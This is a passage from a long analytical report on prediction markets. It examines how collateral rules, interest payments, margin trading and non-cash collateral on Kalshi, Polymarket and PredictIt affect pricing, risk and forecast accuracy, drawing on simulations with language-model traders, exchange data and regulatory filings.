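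The Intrade figures also apply to contracts priced at 20 and 80 cents, while Maresca's events had chances of 5 and 95 percent. Page and Clemen also found little bias at prices very close to $0 and $1. Intrade's customers also had to allow for fees and the chance that Intrade would fail, which the simulated traders did not face.

Another reason may be that the simulated traders gave too little weight to the return they lost by waiting. A YES and a NO together cost $1 and pay $1, so over two years without interest, the two holders give up 8 cents of safe return between them. Both can expect to do better than the safe investment only if their estimates of the probability differ by more than 8 points. After 200 draws each, the most and least optimistic of ten traders would typically differ by about 5 points. Buying shares to resell in a later round could still make sense, but hardly anyone should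 have wanted to hold them to settlement. Yet when trading closed, the traders had 16.9 percent of their wealth in shares.

Prices may therefore have stayed accurate partly because some traders corrected them even when the trade wasn't worth making. Maresca argues that language models tend to be more rational than people, so the cost of waiting should affect them more. The holdings at the close suggest otherwise, at least for this cost.

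### What simulated traders can show about people

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how closely language-model traders resemble people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a trading game where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, and the paper warns against using them in place of human subjects. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compared models with people in laboratory markets, and Maresca cites it as evidence that models are limited in their rationality in similar ways to people.

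Maresca's markets also did not combine information very well. A single trader using only its own 200 draws would miss the true probability by about 1.3 points on average, but even the four-day markets missed by 2 points. Prices became less accurate from round to round in all four versions. It is risky to assume that a fraction of a point gained or lost in these markets would carry over to Kalshi.

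The simulation was simpler than a real two-year market in ways that probably matter. No news arrived during the two years. Real traders can sell their positions while they wait, but nobody in the simulation could sell after the tenth round, so it overstates the cost of waiting. It also overstates the value of interest, because Maresca calculated the interest once, from the final trading price, whereas real payments are uncertain because prices and interest rates change.

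Maresca's study also doesn't show how many people interest would attract. Its ten traders all started with $10,000 and had only one market to trade in, so their behaviour is better evidence of how people already on an exchange might divide their money than of how many others would join. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that interest would make these markets more appealing to savers, but still no better than an ordinary savings product, so savers would stay away. Gamblers prefer quick results. In late March 2024, according to the essay, bettors had staked £5,190 on that year's Wimbledon winner and £227,421 on a minor tennis match already in progress.

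The participation result could still matter for prices. Maresca suggests that long-range markets would be harder to manipulate if they had more money in them. That is plausible, since a manipulator has to outspend whoever trades against them, but the experiment included no manipulators.

### Kalshi's prices and Polymarket's

Market prices give some support to the idea that interest reduces the settlement discount. Gebele and Matthes compared the highest near-certain prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, grouped by weeks left. Kalshi's prices were closer to $1 at most horizons and fell less as the wait grew longer, as one would expect if Kalshi's interest compensates traders for most of the wait.

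Gebele and Matthes don't treat this as proof that interest caused the difference, because the exchanges also differ in their customers, fees, liquidity and settlement methods. The exchanges' collateral rules are a particular problem because the comparison leaves out Polymarket markets where traders can convert NO shares into cash, while Kalshi offers something similar through its collateral return. If the Kalshi sample includes contracts with that feature, some of the difference may come from the early release of cash rather than interest.

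Comparing prices on one exchange before and after it started paying interest would avoid most of these problems. Gebele and Matthes see no clear break in Polymarket's discount when the 4 percent reward began. But their data cover only markets listed up to the end of 2025, a few months into the programme, and by then the near-certain prices they relied on typically came from contracts about 38 days from settlement. Before the 2024 election, the typical wait was 144 days. At 4 percent a year, 38 days of interest on a dollar is 0.4 cents, which would be hard to detect.

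### Interest on selected markets

Polymarket's reward could make prices less accurate in the markets that don't pay it. Where Polymarket does pay it, both YES and NO shares earn it, so a trader can deposit $1, receive one of each, and earn 4 percent a year without betting on anything. Gebele and Matthes argue that traders may then want a higher return before buying near-certain shares that earn no reward.

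Suppose traders used to accept a return of 3 percent a year, so a near-certain share with a year left traded at 97.1 cents. If they can now earn 4 percent on a pair of shares, with the same risk that Polymarket fails, they may pay only 96.2 cents for the near-certain share. The pair is also easier to exit because they can exchange it for a dollar at any time. But if traders already wanted more than 4 percent, as two of the three estimates of the discount suggest, the reward should make little difference. Gebele and Matthes say they don't yet see the effect clearly in the data.

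Some of the reward also goes to money that doesn't improve prices. In Polymarket's own example, a trader holds 30,000 YES shares at 53 cents and 10,000 NO shares at 45 cents, and earns 4 percent a year on the full $20,400. The 10,000 NO shares cancel out 10,000 of the YES shares, so nearly half of that money isn't a bet on either side.

Another weakness of the list of eligible events is that several, such as the 2028 presidential nominations, have many candidates, and conversion already removes most of the discount in such markets. Gebele and Matthes think interest would help more in markets where traders can't get their money out early.

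Kalshi pays interest on all of its prediction markets, so the interest doesn't favour one over another. But Kalshi now also pays 7 percent to customers who hold certain perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset such as gold or Bitcoin and have no settlement date. The offer is temporary and covers at most $100 million. For customers who can use it, these futures now compete for money with a two-year election contract that pays 3.5 percent interest on the same exchange.

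### Collateral that earns a return

An exchange could instead invest the collateral and add the return to the payout. Suppose it invests the dollar behind each pair of shares at 4 percent a year. After two years the dollar has grown to about $1.08, and the winner collects all of it. For a trader who could earn 4 percent elsewhere, $1.08 in two years is worth $1 today, so a share with a 95 percent chance of winning is worth 95 cents however long the market takes to resolve. Because the return goes to the winning share, its holder doesn't depend on daily valuations.

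Maresca also considers paying interest on what traders originally committed instead of on current market value. This would protect a trader whose shares fell in price, but the exchange might have to pay interest on money it doesn't hold. Suppose two people create a pair of YES and NO shares at 50 cents each, and the YES buyer later sells for 80 cents. The new YES holder has committed 80 cents and the NO holder 50, so the exchange would owe interest on $1.30 while holding only $1. Paying interest on market value avoids this problem because the two prices always add up to about a dollar.

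On a blockchain, the collateral would be a token that earns a return. Gebele and Matthes recommend the kind that rises in value while the number of tokens stays the same, such as TrueO's TYD. The program holding the collateral can then still pay one token for each winning share, without dividing up new tokens that arrive in the meantime. Polymarket instead pays its holding rewards separately from the collateral. Since April 2026 it has used its own token, pUSD, as collateral, and it backs pUSD with the stablecoin USDC.

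Collateral that earns a return would cover every market and would cost the exchange less than paying rewards from its own funds. But it would expose every trader to losses on the investment. If the collateral token lost 5 percent of its value, winning shares in every market would pay 5 percent less.

Other companies already offer Polymarket's customers higher returns in exchange for more risk. Robin Markets' *What About Polymarket 4% Holding Rewards?* advertises about 10 percent a year to traders who deposit their shares in its vault, with 4 percent coming from Polymarket and 6 percent from the vault. For a trader with a near-certain share, the additional 6 percent is worth the risk only if the yearly chance of losing the whole deposit is below about 5.5 percent.

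## What would trading on margin change, and what could go wrong?

An exchange can also make it cheaper to wait for a market to settle by requiring less collateral than a trader can lose. This is margin trading, and Kalshi asked the CFTC in September 2026 to let some of its customers do it. Netting frees only money that the trader can't lose, while margin leaves part of a possible loss unfunded, and the exchange has to collect that part if the bet loses.

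### Selling YES at 30 cents

Suppose YES trades at 30 cents with a year to settlement, and a trader thinks the event has a 25 percent chance of happening. Selling YES, which is the same as buying NO at 70 cents, gains 30 cents if the event doesn't happen and loses 70 if it does. The expected gain is 5 cents. The trader could earn 8 percent elsewhere.

| | Full collateral | Margin of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
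| Money posted | 70¢ | 20¢ |
| Expected return on it | 7.1% | 25% |
| Selling pays if belief is below | 24.4% | 28.4% |
| Still owed if the event happens | 0 | 50¢ |

Under full collateral, the trader does better elsewhere and leaves the price alone. With margin, the same forecast is worth trading on.

The 25 percent return overstates what a careful trader can expect to earn, because that trader keeps the other 50 cents in reserve in case the event happens. If the reserve is in Treasury bonds at 4 percent, it earns 2 cents, and the trader expects to make 7 cents on the full 70 cents, or 10 percent. Selling is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the event's probability below 26.4 percent. For this trader, the only benefit of margin is that the reserve can earn a return while the bet is open.

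A less careful trader can use margin to make a bigger bet. With $70,000, a trader can sell 100,000 shares under full collateral or 350,000 at a margin of 20 cents per share. If the event happens, the larger position loses $245,000, which is $175,000 more than the trader posted.

Margin also gives bad incentives to traders who can't or won't pay losses beyond their margin. If such a trader sells YES at 30 cents, they gain 30 cents if the event doesn't happen and lose only 20 if it does. Selling looks profitable to them at any probability below 60 percent, so they might sell even when they believe the event will probably happen.

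Lenders have to allow for this. Suppose a broker lends the trader the missing 50 cents, so the clearing house still holds the full dollar. At 5 percent interest the loan costs 2.5 cents, and the trader's expected return on 20 cents falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. The trade beats the outside return of 8 percent only if the interest rate is below 6.8 percent. If one in ten borrowers who lose the bet fails to repay, a broker who wants to earn 5 percent on average has to charge about 7.7 percent, even if it agrees with the trader about the odds. An honest trader would turn down the loan at that rate because the outside investment would return more.

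### When the price jumps

Margin works well when prices move in small steps. If YES rises from 30 cents to 45 over a week, the seller has lost 15 of the 20 cents posted as margin. The exchange can demand more money (a margin call) or close the position by buying YES at 45 cents, which leaves 5 cents of the margin. But if news takes the price from 30 cents to 99 in a minute, the exchange has no chance to buy at the prices in between.

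When the date of the news is known, as with an election or a central bank meeting, the exchange can demand full collateral beforehand. This protects the exchange, but every seller then has to find the extra money in the same week. Those who can't must buy back their shares, which pushes the price up for reasons unrelated to the event.

Surprises such as the killing of Ali Khamenei are harder to deal with. If an event has a 30 percent chance of happening within a year and is equally likely to happen on any day, its chance on a given day is only about 0.1 percent. Clearing houses commonly set margin on futures to cover at least 99 percent of short-term price moves. Margin set that way from daily moves would not account for the jump this event causes, even though it would happen in three out of ten such contracts.

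Contracts on commodity prices look safer until the deadline is close, because the commodity's own price usually moves gradually. If a contract pays when oil closes above $80 and oil is at $80.05 with a minute left, a ten-cent fall in oil takes YES from well above 50 cents to zero. Elections pose a different problem because one night can settle dozens of contracts in the same direction. A firm that sold contracts on the same party in several states could owe money on all of them at once.

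### Forced out of a winning bet

A trader on margin can also lose money on a correct trade if the price gap widens before it closes. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, illustrate this with two futures contracts on the same German government bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. They assume for simplicity that the contracts are identical. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, posting 6,500 marks of margin in total. If both prices move to 242,500, the arbitrageur collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur who can't find the money has to close the trade at a loss, even though the prices will eventually meet.

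Shleifer and Vishny argue that this is worse for professionals who manage other people's money. Their investors don't fully understand the trade and see only that it has lost money. They may reasonably conclude that the manager is less skilled than they thought and withdraw money just when the trade has become more attractive.

In their model, an asset is certain to be worth *V* in the third period. In each of the first two, other traders undervalue it by *S*. Arbitrageurs have funds *F* and invest *D* of them in the first period. The prices are

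$$p_1=V-S_1+D_1 \qquad p_2=V-S_2+F_2$$

and the arbitrageurs' funds in the second period are

$$F_2=F_1-aD_1\left(1-\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

If *a* is 1, the arbitrageurs lose only what the trade has lost. If it is above 1, their investors withdraw money as well.

In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1. Other traders undervalue it by 30 cents and arbitrageurs invest 20 cents, so the price is 90 cents. Then the undervaluation grows to 40 cents. If the arbitrageurs still had 20 cents, the price would fall to 80 cents. With *a* at 1.2, their funds shrink to 16.4 cents and the price falls to 76.4 cents. They also sell about 4 percent of their holding at that price. Most of the extra 3.6-cent fall comes from the trading loss, since the price would have fallen to 77.1 cents even without withdrawals.

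Arbitrageurs who expect that they could lose funds hold money back from the start. If they see a 50 percent chance that the mispricing will get worse, the first price is 87.4 cents instead of 90. So the possibility of losing funds can weaken a correction even if they never lose any.

Shleifer and Vishny's model has no explicit margin calls, but they note that lenders usually demand immediate repayment when the collateral's value falls close to the amount owed. They think such demands may force more sales than investor withdrawals do, and give Orange County in December 1994 as an example. They also think that some new arbitrageurs would step in, but that arbitrage is specialised, and most people who understand a market will already have committed their money when its price is furthest from its true value.

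Prediction markets are specialised in this way, and many of them are small. Full collateral protects their traders from forced sales. A seller who has posted 70 cents against a YES share at 30 can wait while the price goes to 60 or 90, and still collects the 30-cent gain if the event doesn't happen. (A fund's own investors can still ask for their money back, so full collateral removes the margin call but not every pressure to sell.)

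A trader who sells YES at 30 cents with 20 cents of margin has lost all of it if the price reaches 50 cents. If prices move in small steps and are right on average, that happens to 60 percent of contracts that start at 30 cents, and half of those then settle NO. So if sellers don't add money, three in ten would be forced out of a bet that was going to win, and another three in ten out of a losing bet, which would save them 50 cents a share. At fair prices the missed gains and avoided losses balance out, but a trader who sold because YES was overpriced gives up the rest of the expected correction. The exchange also has to buy YES to close the position, which pushes the price up further.

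Arbitrage between two exchanges would carry the same risk as the bond trade. Suppose a trader sells YES on Kalshi on margin and buys it on Polymarket. If both prices rise, Kalshi demands cash, but the trader's gain is on Polymarket, and the trader can only access it by selling the shares and giving up the hedge.

### What US regulators have allowed

Rule 7.1 in the 2024 rulebook of Kalshi's clearing house, Kalshi Klear, requires full collateral. To offer margin on event contracts, Kalshi therefore needed the CFTC's approval to change its rules and a licensed broker to deal with customers.

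In March 2026, the National Futures Association (NFA), which oversees US derivatives brokers on behalf of the industry, approved a Kalshi affiliate named Kinetic Markets as a futures commission merchant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026). A futures commission merchant is a broker that takes orders for derivatives and handles customers' money. Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans* described this as approval to introduce margin trading, but noted that the CFTC still had to approve partial collateral on the exchange itself.

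Kalshi asked for that approval in September. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, reported that its clearing house wanted to let a few large traders post less than full collateral on some contracts. The request excludes sports, culture and "mention" markets, where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. Hoffman notes that the remaining subjects, such as elections and commodity prices, are the ones that most interest institutions. Excluding sports gives up little of the benefit, because most games settle too soon for locked-up money to cost much. Margin would save traders the most on elections, but a single election result can also produce the largest shortfalls.

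The CFTC does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, though it has acted on related matters. Jones (2026), in *CFTC Formalizes Event Contracts, Opens Door to Crypto Capital*, reported on 25 November that the agency had formalised reporting for fully collateralised event contracts. On 3 December the agency proposed new protections for retail customers in prediction markets and other derivatives. According to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026), the proposal covers subjects including marketing, incentive programmes and the safekeeping of customers' property, and the public will have 60 days to comment once the official notice appears. Neither step would by itself allow Kalshi's large traders to post less collateral.

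Polymarket is further from offering margin trading. The NFA had approved its affiliate PM Derivatives as a broker by early November, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM*. Polymarket said publicly that positions would remain fully collateralised and that any margin service would need further approval. Reuters reported that the broker also needed the CFTC's approval before it could open.

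### Posting bonds or bitcoin instead of cash

An exchange can lower the cost of collateral without requiring less of it by letting traders post assets that earn interest. Suppose the seller in the example posts 70 cents' worth of Treasury bonds and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, the bonds earn 2.8 cents over the year. With the expected gain of 5 cents, the seller expects to make 7.8 cents, or 11.1 percent of the 70 cents, compared with the 8 percent available elsewhere. The clearing house still holds enough to cover the seller's whole possible loss, apart from small changes in the price of the bonds.

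In early November, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* that Kalshi's clearing house had set up a framework for accepting collateral other than cash, starting with US government debt. Initial margin is the collateral a trader posts to open a position. Event contracts may not have been the main reason for the change, since Kalshi was preparing to launch perpetual futures on individual companies' shares. But for long-range election contracts, it could provide much of the expected benefit of margin trading with far less risk.

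Bitcoin is less suitable as collateral. *Anchorage, Kalshi Prime let institutions use custodied bitcoin as margin* (Shubnell, 2026) described an arrangement that lets institutions pledge bitcoin or stablecoins held at Anchorage Digital Bank for trades on Kalshi Prime, in perpetual futures and prediction markets, while the bank keeps custody. The CFTC had issued guidance earlier in the year on using bitcoin, ether and the stablecoin USDC as collateral. As long as event contracts require full collateral, the arrangement presumably lets institutions post different assets for them without reducing the amount they must post.

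Someone who plans to hold bitcoin anyway gives up almost nothing by pledging it. But if a trader pledges $70 of bitcoin against a possible loss of $70 and bitcoin falls by 30 percent, $21 of the loss is no longer covered. Clearing houses deal with this by counting only part of an asset's value, a reduction called a haircut. With a 30 percent haircut, the trader would need to pledge $100 of bitcoin. Even that may not be enough if the bet is on the price of bitcoin, because a trader who sells YES on a crash owes money when the collateral has fallen in value.

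(The CFTC's November guidance on crypto concerns something else. Jones reports that it lets some regulated derivatives firms count bitcoin, ether and stablecoins towards the financial resources they must hold themselves.)

### Who pays the shortfall?

Large investors seem to want access. In March, the head of clearing at the broker Marex told Bloomberg that "very large hedge funds" had been asking for it, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Lands Margin Trading Approval and ARK Invest Partnership*. Lower collateral would let these firms correct prices, or insure themselves against an election result, while tying up less money. But lower collateral may not be enough to attract them. In June, Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that a few market-makers, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna, were experimenting with prediction markets, while most held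 off because of patchy liquidity and legal problems.

The main objection to margin is that when a trader doesn't pay a loss, someone else has to bear it. If the buyer paid 30 cents for YES and the seller posted 20 cents, the clearing house holds 50 cents against a possible payment of $1. Suppose one seller in ten fails to pay the rest when the event happens, and nobody else makes up the difference. Buyers then get an average of 95 cents for each winning share, so a share with a 25 percent chance of winning is worth 23.75 cents instead of 25. Margin would lower the seller's cost of waiting but increase the buyer's counterparty risk.

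Brokers are meant to prevent this. A lawyer interviewed in *The Other CFTC Consultation That Could Have A Big Impact* (O'Boyle, 2026) described the broker's money as an extra layer of protection for the whole system. If one customer defaults, the broker can absorb the loss before it reaches the clearing house. The clearing house would be in trouble only if the broker failed, which is less likely because a broker has many customers with different bets. But on election night, those bets may be more alike than usual.

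Kalshi discussed the risks of margin in a February letter, *Requests for Comment on the Direct Clearing of Derivatives by Retail Participants* (2026), which is mainly about whether small traders should be able to use a clearing house without a broker. The company suggests that an exchange offering margin could automatically close small traders' positions at set prices, arguing that these traders would usually rather get out than add money. Professional traders and companies with hedges tend to prefer to add money and keep the position.

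Automatic closing depends on prices moving gradually, so it would give little protection against a sudden jump in price. It also suits small traders better than the large ones in the September request, who, according to Kalshi, want to hold their positions. For the large traders, protection would have to come mostly from the broker's capital and from margin high enough to cover a jump. On many event contracts, that margin would be close to full collateral.

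Kalshi also proposes separate default waterfalls for contracts with and without full collateral. A default waterfall is the order in which a clearing house draws on different pots of money to cover a loss. Keeping the pots separate would stop a failed bet on a margined contract from using up money set aside for fully collateralised ones. This separation is harder to arrange if a hedge fund posts 20 cents on the same election contract that everyone else pays for in full. The small trader who bought YES from the fund has paid in full, but still depends on someone covering the missing 50 cents.

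Others raised objections in the same consultation, some with a stake in the outcome. Justin Hertzberg, who runs Polymarket's US clearing house, wrote that leverage brings risks that full collateral doesn't. The NFA, whose members include the brokers that direct trading would bypass, warned that bankruptcy rules are unclear for clearing houses that serve both brokers' customers and people who trade directly, as Kalshi's does. If such a clearing house failed, it isn't certain which group would be repaid first. The campaign group Better Markets compared direct clearing to a 2022 proposal by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to offer leveraged bitcoin trades without a broker.

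The comparison with FTX applies less well to Kalshi's later request, which covers a few large traders and came after Kalshi created a licensed broker. FTX also collapsed because it had passed customers' deposits to its own trading firm, which full collateral would not have prevented. The NFA's question about bankruptcy is harder to dismiss, because margin makes a clearing house more likely to end up owing more than it holds.

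## Do looser collateral rules make forecasts more accurate?

Lower collateral helps traders, but people who only read the prices gain nothing unless the prices become better forecasts. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) describes the long-standing hope among enthusiasts that better markets and more bettors will bring more accuracy. For collateral, the argument has four steps:

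1. Correcting a wrong price ties up less money, so traders make more corrections.
2. The prices of linked outcomes add up to something closer to $1.
3. Prices match frequencies more closely.
4. The average forecast error falls.

Making prices add up to $1 doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose the bids for Adams, Brown and Clark are 52, 33 and 21 cents, and their real chances are 52, 27 and 21 percent. Only Brown is overpriced. Because the bids total $1.06, an arbitrageur with no opinion on who will win sells all three, and the price falls furthest where there are fewest bids. If that is Adams, the prices could end up at 46, 33 and 21 cents. They now add up to $1, but Brown is still overpriced and Adams has become underpriced.

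Researchers have followed the argument to different points for different rules.

| Rule | What researchers measured | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| PredictIt's netting | Sum of prices before and after | 2 |
| Polymarket's conversion | Trading profits, price gaps, discount on near-certain shares | 2 and part of 3 |
| Interest on positions | Forecast errors of simulated traders | 4, in a simulation |
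| Margin on event contracts | No results yet | – |

No published study appears to compare forecast error before and after a real exchange changed its collateral rules. Maresca changed one rule in an experiment and measured the error, but the traders were language models and the rule was about interest. Gebele and Matthes contrast that experiment with their own work, which compares prices in real markets whose rules already differed.

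Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes a method for studying the arrival of professional traders. Dalen treats liquidity, coherence and forecast quality as separate outcomes, and expects that forecasts may improve less than trading costs do. So far, Dalen has tried the method only on synthetic data.

### How much error could better calibration remove?

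If shares priced at *p* win with frequency *π*, their expected Brier score is

$$(p-\pi)^2+\pi(1-\pi)$$

The first term is the calibration error. Traders can remove it by pushing the price to *π*, without knowing which of the events will happen. The second term falls only if traders can tell which events in the group are more likely than others, an ability forecasters call resolution.

On Polymarket the first term is usually tiny. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, sorted about 238 million trades into ten price bands and compared the average price in each band with the average payout. The largest gap, just under 1 cent, was for shares priced between 80 and 90 cents, which cost 85.2 cents on average and paid 86.2. Eliminating that gap would lower the Brier score of those prices by less than 0.1 percent.

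The long-range prices that Gebele and Matthes studied have more room to improve because their calibration gap is typically about 7 points. Even there, perfect calibration would lower the Brier score by only about 5 percent. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the averages, but correcting them takes someone who knows which prices are too high. Cheaper capital would make forecasts much more accurate only if it brought in people who know something that prices don't yet reflect.

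### Longshots where traders share collateral

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, by Marcos Cardozo and José Ignacio Rivero-Wildemauwe, is the largest study of collateral and pricing on a real exchange. It covers 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Selling an overpriced 5-cent longshot ties up 95 cents. If this collateral requirement is why longshots stay overpriced, their buyers should lose less in events where traders can share collateral across outcomes. On Polymarket, those events are the negative-risk markets with conversion.

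Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe took every purchase below 10 cents (longshots) and every purchase at 90 cents or more (favourites) in settled markets. They calculated what each would have earned before fees if held to settlement. They averaged the results in two ways, once with each yes-or-no question counting equally and once with all the money pooled. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

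| | Collateral shared | Collateral not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Longshots, questions equal | −7.8% (−13.4 to −2.2) | −5.9% (−8.2 to −3.7) |
| Longshots, money pooled | −25.8% (−72.4 to 20.8) | −9.8% (−22.3 to 2.7) |
| Favourites, questions equal | 0.64% (0.57 to 0.72) | 0.18% (0.14 to 0.22) |
| Favourites, money pooled | 1.29% (0.81 to 1.76) | 0.59% (0.37 to 0.81) |

Longshot buyers lost more where collateral was shared, the opposite of what the collateral explanation predicts, but the difference is well within the margin of error. It is 1.9 points with a margin of about 6 when questions are weighted equally, and 16 points with a margin of about 48 when money is pooled. These results therefore don't rule out that sharing collateral reduced longshot losses by several points.

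Favourites earned more where collateral was shared, so they were more underpriced there, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Waiting could explain some of it, because the returns aren't adjusted for how long the buyer's money was tied up. Conversion doesn't shorten the wait for YES shares on the leading candidate. At 4.36 percent a year, the middle estimate of Polymarket's settlement discount, the 1.29 percent return in shared-collateral events would compensate a buyer for waiting 109 days, and the 0.59 percent return in the other events for waiting 50. If favourites in the shared-collateral events had two months longer to run, the wait alone would explain the difference.

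Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also ran a regression that controls for how long markets last (in broad bands), price, topic, date, earlier trading and the number of questions in the event. Longshot returns where collateral was shared were still about 35 points lower in politics, 15 points lower in sports and 5 points higher in crypto. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. For other topics, returns were also 35 points lower, with a standard error of about 11. Differences in waiting time therefore don't seem to explain the whole pattern.

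These results don't show that sharing collateral makes prices worse, because the events with and without it differ in other ways. In the longshot sample, events with shared collateral averaged about six questions each, while the others averaged two. A long list of candidates gives people more 1-cent and 2-cent outsiders to buy. With questions weighted equally, longshots returned −2 percent in events with a single question, 40 percent in events with two to five, and −34 percent in events with more than 25.

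Longshots in those long lists could be badly overpriced even after conversion has brought their prices down, if demand for longshots is strongest there. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that they didn't follow the same events before and after a change in collateral, and that shared collateral may affect which events Polymarket lists and who trades in them. They could also see only whether traders were able to share collateral, not how much cash anyone put up.

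The results also depend on how returns are averaged. Longshots lost 6.3 percent when questions were weighted equally across the whole exchange, but gained 4.1 percent when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related questions into events and weighted each event equally. They don't report the collateral comparison with events weighted equally.

### Losses without fees or a long wait

The average longshot cost only 1.17 cents, so a small error in its price becomes a large percentage loss. With all the money pooled, longshot buyers lost 19.3 percent, or 0.23 cents per share. A seller who commits nearly 99 cents gives up about that much interest in 20 days at 4.36 percent a year. Collateral costs could therefore cause losses of this size in markets that take a few weeks to settle.

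But longshot buyers also lost money when there was almost no wait. In markets scheduled to close within a day, they lost 10.9 percent when all the money was pooled and 13.1 percent when each question was weighted equally. On a 1-cent share, a 10.9 percent loss is 0.11 cents, while a day's wait costs the seller about 0.01 cents. So something other than the wait must keep most of that error from being corrected.

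Longshot buyers may lose more when settlement is further away, but the data are inconclusive. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe included markets due to close within 30 days, the pooled loss rose to 29.9 percent, but with questions weighted equally, it became a gain of 2.4 percent.

Fees don't explain the bias either. With questions weighted equally, bets on longshots lost 5.2 percent in markets with no reported fee and 13.0 percent in markets with a fee. With money pooled, they lost 20.8 percent in markets with no reported fee, although that figure could be due to chance, and gained 10.0 percent in markets with a fee. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* put the average fee on Kalshi at 1.18 cents per contract in politics and 1.33 cents in sports. These fees are too similar to explain why calibration differs between topics.

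### Does more trading improve prices?

Cheaper capital is supposed to make prices more accurate by bringing more money into the market. In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) tested whether contracts that were easier to trade had more accurate prices. He recorded TradeSports' order books every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006 and kept only the contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or a day's move in a share index.

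The table shows the favourite-longshot bias for contracts with different spreads. The bias is the average gain on contracts priced above 40 percent of the payout minus the average gain on cheaper ones, in points out of 100.

| Spread | Sports | Share indices |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 to 3 points | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 to 5 points | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Over 5 points | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The contracts with the narrowest spreads had the largest bias, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that they were worse calibrated. Tetlock also sorted contracts by trading volume and the number of shares on offer. In five of the six comparisons, the bias was larger in the more liquid half. The cautious conclusion is that liquid contracts were not better calibrated.

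Tetlock also used changes in the exchange's rules, and this is the closest thing to the missing before-and-after study. In September 2004, TradeSports halved its fees on contracts near the top and bottom of the price range and allowed finer price steps. In November it stopped charging people who posted offers. With other factors controlled for, contracts on share indices became more liquid after these changes and their prices moved towards the final outcome more slowly, while sports contracts became less liquid and their prices moved faster.

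The estimated effect was large. For a contract at 55 that will end at 100, halving the spread from 4 points to 2 would, on average, stop the price from reaching 60 in the next half hour. The estimate assumes that the new rules affected how fast prices moved only by changing liquidity. It also relies on just two dates, and the sports on offer change between spring and autumn.

Tetlock's explanation is that people who post offers don't withdraw them when news arrives. During events, when several trades had just happened within a minute, traders who accepted offers gained 1.2 percent in sports and 1.4 percent on share indices, more than the highest round-trip fee, and those who had posted the offers lost the same amounts. A large stack of old offers keeps the price from moving until better-informed traders have accepted them. Lower collateral requirements could therefore slow price changes if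 they let careless traders post larger offers. In quiet periods before events, the pattern reversed, and posted offers kept prices from overreacting to trades that carried no information.

These contracts lasted a day, so tying up collateral cost traders almost nothing. Tetlock's results are therefore evidence about whether more trading improves prices, but not about whether cheaper collateral increases trading in long-term markets.

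The Polymarket data also show little sign that heavy trading corrects mispricing. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted longshot purchases into four groups by how much people had already traded in the same market. Purchases in the most heavily traded group lost 28.7 percent, against 4 to 7 percent in the other three, though the paper gives no margins of error. Qin and Yang found that markets with wider spreads had lower Brier scores, meaning their forecasts were more accurate. They suggest that obscure markets attract specialists, while popular ones attract people who trade on little information. Alternatively, the obscure questions may have been easier, since a market on a near-certainty gets a good Brier score without any skill.

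### Capped, expensive and accurate

PredictIt was another awkward case in 2024. It had higher fees than Kalshi or Polymarket and the $850 cap, yet *Prediction Markets?*, a paper by Clinton and Huang (2025) on the 2024 election, found that 93 percent of its markets beat chance, against 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. These are the figures quoted earlier, and a later version of the paper's abstract specifies that they cover all active political markets on the eve of election night.

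Polymarket, and to a lesser extent Kalshi, had many questions about minor matters, such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word. Good Authority reports that once Clinton and Huang accounted for question type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were not more accurate.

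In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such said the study misunderstood prediction markets and should have measured calibration, on which he called Kalshi "almost perfectly accurate". He has a point about the headline figures if they measure how often the outcome priced above 50 cents happened. Suppose an exchange lists 100 questions, each with a favourite at 67 cents, and 67 of the favourites win. Its prices are perfectly calibrated, but it gets only 67 percent right. An equally well-calibrated exchange with easier questions and favourites at 93 cents would get 93 percent right. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, and DL News notes that Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores.

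Clinton replied that the paper's main point was that the exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated, not how accurate they were. Good Authority adds that Harris's and Trump's prices did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Some of those gaps may have been too small for traders to profit after paying the spread. The gaps were most common in the last two weeks, when locking up money cost the least, so collateral is unlikely to have been the main cause.

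PredictIt had used netting for years by then, so its result doesn't show that tight collateral rules help. The result does count against the idea that accuracy depends on how much money people can bet. Some of PredictIt's accuracy could also have come from traders watching prices on larger exchanges. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential race to see where lasting price changes began, and attributed nearly 85 percent of this price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair together.

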